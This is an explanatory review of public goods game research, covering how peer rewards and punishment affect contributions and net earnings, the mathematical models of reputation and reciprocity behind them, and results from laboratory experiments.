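# Rewards and punishment in cooperation experiments: the effects of reputation and retaliation

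## How rewards and punishments work in cooperation games

A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide it. Local roads, a clean shared kitchen and lower carbon emissions are examples. Each person has a reason to leave the effort to others, and if enough people do so, the group ends up with less than its members wanted. Economists and psychologists study this problem with the public goods game, which small groups play in a laboratory for real money. Players pay into a common pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool, and every member receives an equal share. A free rider takes the share but pays in little or nothing.

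Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published the first experiments with the standard version in 1981. Their players met for a single round and free rode much less than the researchers had expected from economic theory, as Andreoni and Croson (2008) recount in *Partners versus Strangers*. In repeated games, players usually begin by contributing 40 to 60 percent of their money, Nikiforakis (2004) notes in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, and contributions then fall round by round.

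Group members can try to stop the decline themselves. In peer punishment, a player pays to reduce a chosen group member's earnings, and in peer reward, a player pays to increase them. Researchers have studied punishment in these games for more than two decades and still dispute how well it works, according to *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025).

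### One round in numbers

Many of the experiments share one set of numbers. Four players each start a round with 20 units and decide, without knowing the others' choices, how much to put into the pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it four ways, so every unit in it pays each player 0.4. A player's earnings for the round are:

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contribution

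The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount each player gets back for every unit that anyone contributes. It must be below 1, or players would lose nothing by contributing and there would be no dilemma. Multiplied by the number of players, it must exceed 1 (here it is 1.6), or the group would gain nothing from the pool.

If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 units and each earns 20 − 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 32. If only one withholds everything, the pool holds 60 units, the three contributors earn 24 each, and the free rider earns 44. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps the original 20, and a lone contributor among three free riders earns only 8.

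A player who withholds all 20 units therefore gains 12, whatever the others do. Each of the other three loses 8, so the group is 12 worse off. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing. In a game of known length, this holds in every round, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

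Real players cooperate at first, but the basic game gives them no good way to respond to someone who doesn't. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) point out in *Positive interactions promote public cooperation* that a contributor can respond to a free rider only by cutting their own contribution, which hurts the other contributors just as much.

### Adding rewards and punishments

The usual remedy is to add a second stage to every round. Players see what each member of the group contributed and can then spend money to reward or punish individual members. In the version that Rand and colleagues used, a player can spend 4 units to take 12 from any other player or to give that player 12. The number of units the target gains or loses for each unit spent is called the leverage, and here the leverage is 3 for both rewards and punishments.

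At that leverage, one punishment cancels the profit from free riding. It cuts the earnings of a player who withholds everything from 44 in the first stage to 32, which is what the player would have earned by contributing. A second punishment leaves the free rider worse off than if they had contributed. Rewards give the same incentive. Suppose one member of the group rewards everybody who contributes in full. A contributor then earns 32 + 12 = 44, the same as the free rider, who gets no reward. Rand and colleagues remark that denying someone a reward is in effect a less aggressive form of punishment.

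A punisher pays only when somebody free rides, so punishment works as a threat at no cost in a group that cooperates fully. By contrast, a rewarder has to keep paying in every round in which others contribute. For the group as a whole, however, each punishment destroys 16 units (4 from the punisher and 12 from the target), while each reward creates 8.

Groups can therefore earn more in games with rewards than in games with punishment only. With punishment only, the group does best when everyone contributes and nobody punishes, which gives each player 32 units per round. With rewards, everyone can contribute and also reward the three others. Each player then spends 12 units on rewards and receives 36, for a total of 32 − 12 + 36 = 56.

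This depends on how much the target loses for each unit the punisher spends. If spending 4 units took only 4 from the target, it would take three punishers to cancel the gain of 12. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, conclude that punishment makes a group better off only where players can inflict a heavy loss at little cost to themselves. One punishment costs the group 16 units, and a free rider who returns to full contribution adds 12 per round, so the punishment pays for itself only if the change lasts at least two rounds.

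A reward with a leverage of 1 only moves money from one player to another, and below 1 the recipient gains less than the giver spends. Leverage varies considerably between experiments. Alsobay and colleagues let the leverage of punishment range from 1 to 4 but that of reward only from 0.5 to 1.5, so a reward in their games never created as much money as one in the 2009 experiment.

In some designs, leverage (the target's loss divided by the punisher's cost) is not fixed. In Fehr and Gächter (1999), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the working paper behind the design that most later studies copied, each punishment point removes a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings, and the punisher's total cost rises from 1 unit for one point to 30 units for ten. If a free rider has earned 44 units, one point removes 4.4 units at a cost of 1, a leverage of 4.4, while ten points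 remove all 44 at a cost of 30, a leverage of about 1.5.

### Contributions and net earnings

Researchers judge rewards and punishments by how much players contribute to the pool and how much they earn after all the costs and effects of rewarding and punishing. Contributions can rise while net earnings fall if rewarding and punishing cost the group more than it gains from the extra cooperation.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012) show this in *In the long-run we are all dead*. They ran the 20-unit game above for 30 rounds, with a punishment leverage of 3. In one version, players could punish, punish back and go on punishing within the same round. They contributed 12.63 units on average, against 5.17 in groups without punishment. By the formula, contributions of 12.63 should bring each player about 27.6 units a round. But punishment used up most of the gain from the extra contributions. Players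 earned little more than those who could not punish, who averaged 23.1 units, and the difference was not significant.

Rewards can also make contributions and earnings diverge. Four players who contribute nothing but all reward one another earn 20 − 12 + 36 = 44 each, more than the 32 that perfect contributors earn without rewards, so high earnings in a reward game don't prove that anyone is supporting the public good. High contributions may not mean that the group is better off, either. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (2020) reports two experiments with an inefficient public good, one not worth its cost to the group. Contributions to it were higher when players could reward each other and kept fixed ID numbers, even though participants understood that it was inefficient.

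The different maximum earnings also make results harder to compare. Rand and colleagues report earnings both in units and as a percentage of the maximum possible. A group that contributes fully and spends nothing in the second stage earns 32 units per player under either system, but that is 100 percent of the maximum with punishment and 57 percent with reward. Alsobay and colleagues use a scale on which 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes fully with no rewards. A group that contributes and rewards fully, earning 56 units per player, would score 3 on that scale. Both measures are valid, but readers need to know which one a result uses.

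### Why anyone would pay

Since rewarding and punishing cost money, each player would like somebody else to do it. Suppose three players contribute and one free rides. A contributor who punishes the free rider ends the round with 20 units, while the other two contributors end with 24. If the punishment works and the free rider contributes fully in the next round, all three gain 8 units, including the two who didn't pay for the punishment. Economists call it second-order free riding when players contribute to the pool but leave others to pay for the rewards and punishments. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit observe that punishing these players as well only moves the problem up a level, because someone has to pay for that punishment too.

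Between any two players, the reward stage is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not rewarding the other, but both do better if both reward. If both reward, each nets 8. If only one does, that player loses 4 and the other gains 12. If the two will meet again, each has a reason to keep rewarding. The repayment goes only to the player who gave the reward, whereas the whole group shares the benefit of a successful punishment.

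That repayment is an example of direct reciprocity, which means treating someone according to how they treated you. Indirect reciprocity means treating someone according to how they treated others. It does not require the same two people to meet twice, but the person deciding how to act needs to know the other's reputation. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, show how the two can conflict with an example in which Bob has been good to Alice, but she sees him let other people down. She has to decide whether to judge him by how he treated her or by how he treated them.

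### Matching and identity

How much players can reciprocate depends on what the experimenter lets them know. One design choice is whether to keep groups together. With partner matching, the same people play together in every round, while with stranger matching, the experimenter forms new groups each time. James Andreoni introduced the comparison in 1988. He expected partners to cooperate more because they had reputations to protect, but found that strangers did. Andreoni and Croson later tallied such comparisons and found that partners contributed more in five, strangers contributed more in four, and four showed no difference. These games had no rewards or punishments, so they provide little evidence about reciprocity between individuals, but they suggest that keeping a group together is not enough to raise contributions.

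Experimenters separately choose whether to give players a persistent identity, a fixed label that lets others link their actions across rounds without knowing who they are. Laboratory players rarely learn each other's real identities. Rand and colleagues gave each member of a group a number from 1 to 4 for the whole session, so player 3 was always the same unknown person.

Partner matching, which keeps the same players together, does not guarantee that they can track one another's behavior from round to round. Fehr and Gächter kept some groups together for ten rounds but shuffled the columns of contributions on the screen, so players could not tell whether the free rider in round four was also the free rider in round three. They told players how much punishment they had received in total, but not who had sent it. Nikiforakis also prevented this tracking by changing players' numbers every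 round, but showed players who had punished them and let them retaliate before the round ended.

| Design | Same group each round | Same labels each round | Players learn who punished them | What players can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, strangers | No | No | No | Respond only to this round's contributions |
| Fehr and Gächter, partners | Yes | No | No | The same, though the group can settle on a common standard |
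| Nikiforakis, partners | Yes | No | Yes | Retaliate within the round |
| Engelmann and Nikiforakis, repeated punishment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Retaliate at any time and build reputations |
| Rand and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Retaliate, repay rewards and build reputations |

When an experiment hides who punished or rewarded whom, players cannot earn a reputation for rewarding contributors or punishing free riders. They also cannot take revenge, because they don't know whom to target. The main form of revenge in these experiments is counter-punishment, which means punishing someone for having punished you.

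Fehr and Gächter hid this information because they wanted to know whether people would punish free riders with nothing to gain from it, so they had to rule out every future benefit. The design suits that question, but it seems lopsided as a comparison of rewards and punishment. Secrecy protects punishers from retaliation, the main risk they face, and removes the chance of repayment, which gives people a selfish reason to reward. Only experiments can show how much this matters in practice.

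Whether rewards work as well as punishment depends on the outcome measured and on what the players know. Rand and colleagues kept players in fixed groups with fixed numbers, so they could recognise each other, and found that rewards matched punishment in contributions and beat it in earnings. This result may hold only when players can recognise each other, as most earlier experiments withheld that information and found punishment more effective.

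## What mathematical models predict

Most mathematical models favour punishment over rewards, largely because of what each costs to keep up. Take a population of 100 people, a share x of whom cooperate, and let it cost 4 units to reward or punish one person, as in the experiment by Rand and colleagues. Then:

cost of rewarding every cooperator = 400x

cost of punishing every free rider = 400(1 − x)

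| Share who cooperate | Cost of rewarding all cooperators | Cost of punishing all free riders |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 380 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 95% | 380 | 20 |
| 100% | 400 | 0 |

Rewards are cheaper than punishment while fewer than half of the people cooperate, but punishment is cheaper after that, and at full cooperation the threat of it costs nothing. *'First carrot, then stick' promotes cooperation* illustrates the first case with an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. If an arts fund needs donations from only 5 percent of the population, it can print the donors' names in a programme, but it would be silly to punish the other 95 percent. Hilbe and Sigmund (2010) conclude in *Incentives and opportunism* that the best way to turn free riders into cooperators is to begin with rewards and switch to punishment later.

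Rewards with a leverage above 1 make the population richer, but each person would rather let others pay for the rewards, so modelers have to explain why anyone pays.

### Reputation as a reason to pay

Evolutionary game theory models cooperation without assuming that people reason about their interests. A model starts with a population whose members follow different fixed strategies. They play, and some then copy strategies that earned more, so a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average.

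*Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) reduces the public goods game to two players who can each send the other a gift. The gift costs the giver c and gives the receiver a larger benefit b. Each player can then fine a partner who sent nothing, which costs the punisher γ and the target β. Because β is larger than c, a player who expects a fine does better to send the gift.

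Suppose everyone gives and would punish anyone who doesn't. A player who gives but would never punish earns just as much, since there is nobody to fine, so non-punishers can become more common by chance. Once the share of punishers drops below c/β, where c is the cost of giving and β is the fine, keeping the gift saves more than the expected fine. Free riders then spread until there are no gifts or fines. With the example values c = 1 and β = 2, this can happen once fewer than half of the players would punish.

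Reputation prevents the drift away from punishment. Sigmund and colleagues add a small probability, μ, that a giver learns that a partner never punishes and so withholds the gift. If the gift is worth b to the partner, a non-punisher loses μb on average, so punishers earn more than non-punishers even when everyone cooperates. Any μ above zero makes cooperation stable once it is established. A population of free riders who never punish is also stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies.

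In the version with rewards, the receiver of a gift can pay γ to return β to the giver. Reputation helps cooperation start but doesn't secure it. A free rider who learns that a partner rewards gifts will send that partner one, so rewarders do well even among free riders. But once nearly everyone gives, a player who stops rewarding saves γ each time and loses only μb on average, because few givers find out and withhold their gifts. Rewards die out, then gifts, and the population never settles. Sigmund and colleagues conclude that punishment works much better than rewards and that neither works without reputation.

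The model's conclusion about rewards holds only if μ, the share of gifts that non-rewarders lose because of their reputation, is small. In its example, receiving a gift adds 3 to a player's payoff and giving a reward subtracts 1, so among givers, rewarding yields a higher payoff than not rewarding once μ exceeds one third. That could easily happen in a group of four with fixed labels, but probably wouldn't in a game with strangers.

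Experimenters could test the mechanism by controlling what players know about each other. In the model, punishment works only if cooperators believe that a partner might be a non-punisher, and rewards work only if free riders believe that a partner might be a rewarder. In the model of *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, a reputation for punishing can deter others even when finding out who has punished recently reduces their payoff.

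### Starting with rewards and ending with punishment

Hilbe and Sigmund put both incentives into one model. People meet in random pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up some of their own payoff to help the other. Recipients can reward donors who help, punish donors who refuse, do both, or do neither. With probability μ, donors know in advance whether the recipient uses incentives. When they don't know, some help by default and others refuse.

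In a population that refuses to help by default and uses no incentives, a person who starts to punish gains b from each donor who knows their record and loses γ punishing each donor who does not. Punishing is therefore profitable only if μ, the probability that a donor knows their partner's record, is above γ/(b + γ). With b = 4 and γ = 2, this threshold is one third. A person who starts to reward gets the same help from informed donors but rewards only those who have helped. Since the help is worth more than the reward costs, rewarding is profitable at any μ above zero.

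As rewards become common, people who help by default earn more than people who refuse, so helping by default spreads through the population. Rewarders then pay for every act of help, while punishers receive the same help and have almost nobody to punish. Punishers therefore replace rewarders. In simulations with 100 players and no information about partners, a population of free riders took an average of 500 mutations (random changes of strategy) to abandon free riding when rewards were available, and almost 500,000 when they were not. The difference disappeared as players' information improved.

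*Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* found a similar sequence in larger groups, where people could also stay out of the game and those who paid for incentives did so through a shared fund. Rewarders gradually took over almost the whole population, and then punishers replaced them. Without rewards, the population kept cycling among contributors, free riders and people who stayed out.

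This change can leave people worse off. Cooperators who reward others earn b − c + β − γ from each exchange, while those who only threaten to punish earn b − c, a large difference at a leverage of 3. Hilbe and Sigmund also acknowledge that their model gets the 2009 experiment wrong. It predicts that punishers would displace rewarders in those groups, because a punisher who never rewards anyone still collects rewards from others. They point out that a real player who receives no reward from a group member feels cheated and stops rewarding that person.

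The model leaves out direct reciprocity and counter-punishment, so its prediction applies best where the same two people rarely meet again but others can see how they behave. To test it, experimenters would have to let players in such a setting both reward and punish, and check whether rewards dominate early and punishment later. The head start from rewards should also shrink as players learn more about their partners.

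Hilbe and Sigmund also point out that a model built on reputation cannot explain why people in experiments cooperate and punish even when they know that nobody can track them. They suggest that human psychology evolved in small communities where people could rarely count on going unobserved. If they are right, behaviour in an anonymous experiment can neither confirm nor refute the model.

### Rules for judging others

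In some models of reward and punishment, a person's reputation records only whether they reward or punish. Models of indirect reciprocity usually give each person a general reputation, good or bad, and study a simple game in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b. Whether cooperation survives depends on the rule observers use to judge the donor.

Under image scoring, the simplest rule, helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one, whoever the recipient is. People therefore have a reason to help free riders, because refusing would damage their own reputations. The standing rule removes this reason by excusing a refusal when the recipient has a bad reputation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule first-order if it considers only the donor's action, as image scoring does. A second-order rule,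 such as standing, also considers the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's own. Eight third-order rules, called the leading eight, reliably support cooperation between pairs.

Wei and colleagues extended models of reputation to public goods games, where several people interact at once. The rules that best sustained cooperation in groups of three had players contribute only if everyone else in the group had a good reputation. Rules of this type remained stable even when contributions were multiplied by as little as 1.1. But withholding also hurts group members with good reputations, and under some of these rules, once too many people have bad reputations, almost everyone ends up with one.

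Once people can punish, observers also need rules for judging punishers. The table compares these rules for a game in which punishing costs less than helping.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Standing, extended to punishment | Rules that require punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses to help a good person | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad person | Good | Good | Good or bad |
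| Refuses to help a bad person | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Punishes a bad person | Not covered | Good or bad | Good |
| Punishes a good person | Not covered | Bad | Bad |

Under the rules in the last column, people lose their good reputation if they only refuse to help a free rider instead of punishing them. This penalty for second-order free riding gives people a selfish reason to punish.

### Punishing compared with refusing help

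In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) examined all 64 rules that assign a donor's reputation based on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. They combined each rule with nine ways of behaving and found that cooperation was stable under two of the nine. In both, people help those with a good reputation. In one, they refuse to help those with a bad reputation, and in the other, they pay to punish them.

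Observers in this model assign the wrong reputation with probability m. Ohtsuki and colleagues define the accuracy of reputations as q = 1 − 2m, which is 1 when observers never err and 0 when they judge at random. Refusing to help people with bad reputations sustains cooperation if q > c/b, and punishing them sustains it if q > max(c, γ)/(b + β). The second condition is often easier to meet, because a person with a bad reputation both loses the help and suffers the punishment.

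A strategy that keeps cooperation stable can still leave people worse off. In one example, helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 2, while punishing costs 0.5 and takes 2 from the target. Refusing to help people with bad reputations sustains cooperation as long as observers get fewer than 25 percent of reputations wrong. Punishing them instead can sustain it with up to 37.5 percent wrong, but above about 28.6 percent, people earn less than they would if nobody helped or punished anyone. Punishing is therefore the best strategy only when between 25 and 28.6 percent of reputations are wrong.

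Punishing people with bad reputations can earn less than refusing to help them, because every mistaken bad reputation leads to a punishment that costs the pair 2.5 units, including 2 from the target. If observers get a quarter of reputations wrong, people who refuse help earn an average of 0.75 units per encounter, and people who punish earn 0.125. If a harsher punishment takes 2.5 units from the target, punishing is never the best arrangement.

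The result requires that donors can refuse to help a particular person, which players in a basic public goods game cannot do, and that observers always see what donors do but sometimes assign them the wrong reputation. Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed a test in which players build reputations over many rounds and can help, refuse or punish in each round. They predict that punishment will be inefficient under most conditions. An experimenter would have to compare net earnings, since punishment could raise the rate of helping and still reduce net earnings.

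Yohsuke Murase questioned the assumption about what observers see. In *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024), his model predicts that punishment helps sustain indirect reciprocity when refusals to cooperate are hard to detect. Kim and Murase's *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) compares several ways in which reputation information can be incomplete.

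In one version, observers miss some of the donor's actions and leave the donor's reputation unchanged when they do. This makes no difference, because two effects cancel exactly. Observers update reputations less often, but each reputation lasts longer and so matters more.

In another version, reputations fade, so a recipient's reputation is known only with probability p. Refusing to help those with a bad reputation then sustains cooperation only if pb is greater than c. If people punish them instead, cooperation is stable as long as p(b + β) is greater than both c and γ. With the numbers from the example above, reputations must be known more than half of the time for refusal to work and more than a quarter of the time for punishment to work. If people treat strangers with unknown reputations as good, punishment causes almost no loss, because everyone cooperates and there is hardly anybody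 to punish.

| What goes wrong | Effect on cooperation | Does punishment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Observers miss an action and leave the reputation unchanged | None | Not needed |
| A reputation becomes unknown | Harder to sustain | Yes |
| Observers assign a reputation at random | Harder to sustain | No |
| Somebody who means to help fails to do so | Harder to sustain | No |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | Harder to sustain | Yes |

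Punishment helps when errors let free riders escape notice, and it backfires when errors make cooperators look like free riders. An experiment could test this by hiding some players' records in one treatment and scrambling them in another. Where refusing help is too weak a deterrent, punishment should raise earnings when records are hidden and lower them when records are scrambled. Kim and Murase assume that everybody agrees about who is good, bad or unknown. The results could change if people form private opinions and disagree.

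*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) describes conditions in which punishment raises a population's average payoff. In its model, reciprocators help people with a good reputation, punish people with a bad one, and, after receiving help, help the next person they meet. They coexist with a minority of free riders. If help is valuable enough and fines are large enough relative to what punishers give up to impose them, the gain from having fewer free riders exceeds the losses from punishment.

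The model's result depends on observers who never make mistakes and who apply a demanding rule. Someone who helps a free rider, for example, can get a bad reputation and become a target. The losses in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model came from errors, so it is not very surprising that they disappear in a model without any. To support the model, an experiment would have to find that people think less of someone who helps free riders.

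### Free riders who punish contributors

In most of these models, only cooperators punish, and they punish only free riders. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) applies that restriction to a game that people can decline to play. Those who stay out receive a small fixed income, which is more than they would earn in a group of free riders and less than they would earn in a group of contributors. Without punishment, the population cycles as free riders displace contributors, people who stay out displace free riders, and contributors displace people who stay out. Once contributors can punish free riders, the cycle stops at cooperation.

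In earlier models, only contributors could punish, and they could punish only free riders. Experiments had shown that some people also punish contributors, so Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, let every type of player punish any other type. This raised the number of strategies from four to 24. On average across 100,000 random sets of costs and benefits, players cooperated 34 percent of the time without punishment, 87 percent when only contributors could punish free riders, and 34 percent with all 24 strategies.

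Punishment can protect any strategy from the one that would displace it. Contributors can punish free riders, free riders can punish people who stay out, and people who stay out can punish contributors, so the population can get stuck with any of the three strategies. High cooperation survived mainly where the public good was very productive and punishment was very weak. In those cases, the average punishment took 0.11 from the target's payoff, compared with 7.45 across all cases.

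In the model, people who had stayed out of the game did most of the punishing of contributors. Rand and Nowak looked for this pattern in two online experiments. People who chose a fixed income over playing when the game was optional contributed less when they had to play. In the second experiment, they also punished high contributors more than other players did. Rand and Nowak call this evidence preliminary and note that other explanations are possible.

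The experiments show who punishes, but they don't test the main claim, which is about how that punishment affects cooperation. Testing it would require comparing groups in which only contributors can punish with groups in which everybody can. The model also leaves out reputation and repeated meetings, so it is little help in predicting what happens in groups whose members know one another's records. In those groups, contributors could see who had attacked them and respond, which could help or harm cooperation.

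### Rewarding those who reward

People who reward and punish others would lose less by doing so if they were rewarded for it. Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2015) modelled this in *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* with three types of people: those who cooperate and provide incentives, those who only cooperate, and those who do neither. A donor decides whether to help, a second person can reward or punish the donor, and a third can reward or punish the second for their response. Okada and colleagues analysed 24 combinations of these incentives.

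Systems that only rewarded or punished donors never sustained cooperation. Punishment without rewards failed because of the drift that Sigmund and colleagues described, in which non-punishers accumulate unnoticed while everyone cooperates. Systems that rewarded donors but gave the rewarders nothing in return did worst, never reaching cooperation even temporarily. Rewarders give up some of their payoff at every step, so they lose out to cooperators who don't reward.

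Every system that could sustain cooperation either rewarded people for rewarding donors or punished them for failing to. Punishing people who failed to reward donors sustained cooperation under a wider range of costs. When incentives had high leverage, though, rewarding the rewarders could start cooperation with fewer committed people.

Direct reciprocity has much the same effect in a fixed group. The players in Okada and colleagues' model do not meet repeatedly, so Okada and colleagues had to assume that anyone willing to reward or punish donors would also reward or punish the people who do so. This excludes by definition people who do only the first, so they did not have to explain why anyone pays to do the second. To support this assumption, an experiment would have to show that people who do the first also tend to do the second, even when the second costs money and brings no repayment.

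### Rewards for a consistent record

In 2026, Alina Glaubitz and Feng Fu of Dartmouth College published a model in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to explain why some people become steady cooperators while others keep free riding. Players in the model play many rounds of a threshold public goods game, in which the group benefits only if contributions reach a certain level. Dartmouth's *For Cooperation That Lasts, Reward Beats Punishment* gives vaccination as an example, since a disease stops spreading only when enough people are vaccinated.

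Glaubitz and Fu used adaptive dynamics to model how people's readiness to cooperate shifts in small steps toward higher payoffs. When consistent cooperators received rewards, the population split into volunteers, who always contributed, and free riders, who never did. The split was sharpest under an all-or-nothing scheme, in which a player lost the whole reward after a single lapse. Larger rewards drew more people into the volunteer group, and above a certain size they made cooperation widespread. Punishing consistent free riders did not produce a steady split at any setting.

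Two features of the model seem to cause this. Incentives depend on a player's whole record, so contributing half the time earns little or nothing, and the group can reach its threshold without everyone's help. A split also leaves a lasting group of free riders, which would be a poor result in an ordinary public goods game, where every missing contribution reduces the return. Fu adds that anyone using such rewards would need to know whether the cooperation is worth the cost of the rewards.

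Nobody has tested the model on people, and Fu describes a behavioural study as a next step. It would need groups that play many rounds towards a threshold, with a bonus for a perfect record in some groups and a fine for persistent free riding in others. The researchers would have to look at each player's record, because a group of half volunteers and half free riders has the same average contribution as one in which everybody contributes half the time.

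## Experiments where players cannot track one another

Most of the models rely on reputation to explain why anyone would pay to punish. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran experiments in which players could not build reputations, and people still punished free riders. Their results made punishment the favoured tool for promoting cooperation, and the first researchers to compare it with rewards mostly also kept players from tracking one another.

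### Punishment with nothing to gain

In early 1996, Fehr and Gächter had 112 students at the University of Zurich play the 20-unit game in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together and others changed every round. Whether punishment came first or second varied between sessions, so the researchers could see the effects of both introducing and removing it.

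| Groups | Punishment possible | Average contribution, all ten rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Strangers | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Partners | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

The threat of punishment alone raised contributions. Players who began without punishment contributed much more in round 11, the first round with it, than in round 10, although nobody had been punished yet. In the sessions that began with punishment, contributions dropped as soon as it was removed.

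Punishment fell mainly on free riders. Among partners, a player who gave at least 14 units less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two thirds of their earnings for the round. When partners punished someone who had held back part of their money, that player gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time, by 4.6 units on average. Among strangers the figure was 78 percent, and the average rise was 3.8 units. Some of these players would probably have given more anyway, since someone who has contributed almost nothing has little room to go lower.

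Partners cooperated more than strangers even though neither could recognise individual players from one round to the next, so personal reputation cannot explain the gap. Partners seem to have settled on a common standard. In the last round, 82.5 percent of them contributed everything. Strangers' contributions were spread over the whole range, and the most common choice, 15 units, accounted for only 14 percent.

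Punishment had a weaker effect on earnings. By the earnings formula, the extra contributions were worth about 4.7 units per round to each stranger and 5.7 to each partner. At first, the costs of punishment cancelled this gain. Partners earned more with punishment than without it from round four onwards, but strangers did so only in the last two rounds, so they would have earned more without punishment if the game had stopped after eight. By the final round, punishment raised earnings by about 20 percent for partners and 10 percent for strangers.

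In an experiment published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter arranged the groups so that no two players met twice, so a player who turned a free rider into a contributor would never benefit from it. Each unit a punisher spent took 3 units from the target. Contributions rose when players could punish and fell when they could not. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders.

Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) point out that even these players might have had a selfish motive, since they might hope that punishing one person would lead others to punish too, eventually disciplining the people they meet later. To remove this motive, the researchers did not tell players about the punishment they had received until ten rounds were over. Players did not punish significantly more or less than usual, according to *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*. Many people seem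 willing to pay to punish a free rider even when doing so cannot affect how others treat them later.

### Rewards and punishment side by side

In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (2007), Sefton, Shupp and Walker tested rewards and punishment in a design close to Fehr and Gächter's partner version. Groups of four students stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round a player had six tokens, worth 10 cents each if kept and 5 cents to every member of the group if contributed. From round 11, players in some groups also received six extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on the others. Each token spent gave the target 10 cents as a reward or took 10 cents away as punishment, a leverage of 1. The computer shuffled the order of the players on the screen every round, and players learned how much reward or punishment they had received but not who had sent it.

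Nine groups played under each condition. The table shows averages calculated from the published group data, with earnings as a share of the maximum possible.

| Rounds 11–20 | Average contribution | Contribution in last round | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 43% | 31% | 81% |
| Rewards | 59% | 20% | 86% |
| Punishment | 59% | 51% | 70% |
| Both | 73% | 64% | 87% |

Rewards and punishment raised average contributions by the same amount, but only punishment sustained them. Contributions in the reward groups stayed well above the baseline until round 17, then collapsed and ended below it. Players spent 41 percent of their extra tokens on rewards in round 11 and 3 percent in round 20. Spending on punishment fell more slowly, from 31 percent to 16 percent, and contributions held up. Sefton and colleagues concluded that punishment was the better way to sustain contributions.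 Rewards did worse relative to punishment when players had the tools for 20 rounds instead of ten. Three groups of each kind played this longer version, and the punishment groups contributed 68 percent on average while the reward groups contributed 45 percent.

Groups earned more with rewards than with punishment. Groups with punishment earned less than groups with no tool, because each token spent on punishing destroyed 20 cents. Two of the nine groups accounted for much of this loss. They spent more than half of their extra tokens punishing one another, still contributed only about half of their money, and ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished. The evidence that punishment raises contributions is also weaker than the averages suggest, because with only nine groups the difference between punishment and no tool was not statistically significant. The increase with rewards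 was borderline (p = 0.089), and only the increase with both tools was significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.016).

When players could both reward and punish, they punished about a quarter as much as players who could only punish. In round 11 they spent 42 percent of their extra tokens on rewards and 8 percent on punishment, and in round 20 they spent 8 and 10 percent. This shift loosely resembles Hilbe and Sigmund's model, in which rewards get cooperation started and punishment then takes over. But donors in the model sometimes know a partner's record, while these players never did, and the players may have cut rewards simply because the game was about to end.

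Groups seem to prefer rewards to punishment when they can choose. Matthias Sutter, Stefan Haigner and Martin Kocher let groups vote on whether to add rewards or punishment to a public goods game. Most groups that added a tool chose rewards, although punishment sustained higher contributions. Groups also cooperated more under a rule they had voted for than under the same rule imposed by the experimenters. The preference for rewards makes more sense if players care about what they take home or dislike being punished than if they want the highest contributions.

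### A single round

Players in repeated games have some reason to invest in the group's future, even when they can't tell its members apart. Walker and Halloran (2004), in *Rewards and Sanctions and the Provision of Public Goods in One-Shot Settings*, removed that reason. Their 48 students each made decisions in five situations, always in a new group of four, and made all five contribution decisions before anyone could reward or punish. Nobody saw how others used rewards or punishments, so students couldn't learn from those decisions or use their own to influence others.

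Neither rewards nor punishment made a difference. Players contributed 53 percent of their money when they had neither, 48 percent with rewards and 52 percent with punishment, and the gaps were not significant. Net earnings were 79, 76 and 75 percent of the maximum, respectively. In two of the situations, a reward or punishment had a 50 percent chance of being twice as large and otherwise did nothing, but this changed little.

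In each situation, more than a third of players paid to reward or punish somebody, and together they spent about 20 percent of the tokens available for it. They tended to reward high contributors and punish low contributors. So people were willing to reciprocate with strangers they would never meet again, but others did not contribute more in anticipation of it.

Players had little reason to contribute. A player who kept all ten tokens gained $5 compared with contributing them all. Each token spent on punishment took only 20 cents from its target, so the other three players would have had to spend 25 of their 30 tokens to cancel the gain. At the rate people actually punished, they would have spent about six, taking away $1.20. In the experiment by Sefton and colleagues, punishment also took from the target only as much as the punisher spent, but a complete free rider gained only 30 cents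 per round, and the others could cancel that with three of their 18 tokens. Punishment may therefore have failed in the single round as much because free riding was so profitable as because there were no later rounds.

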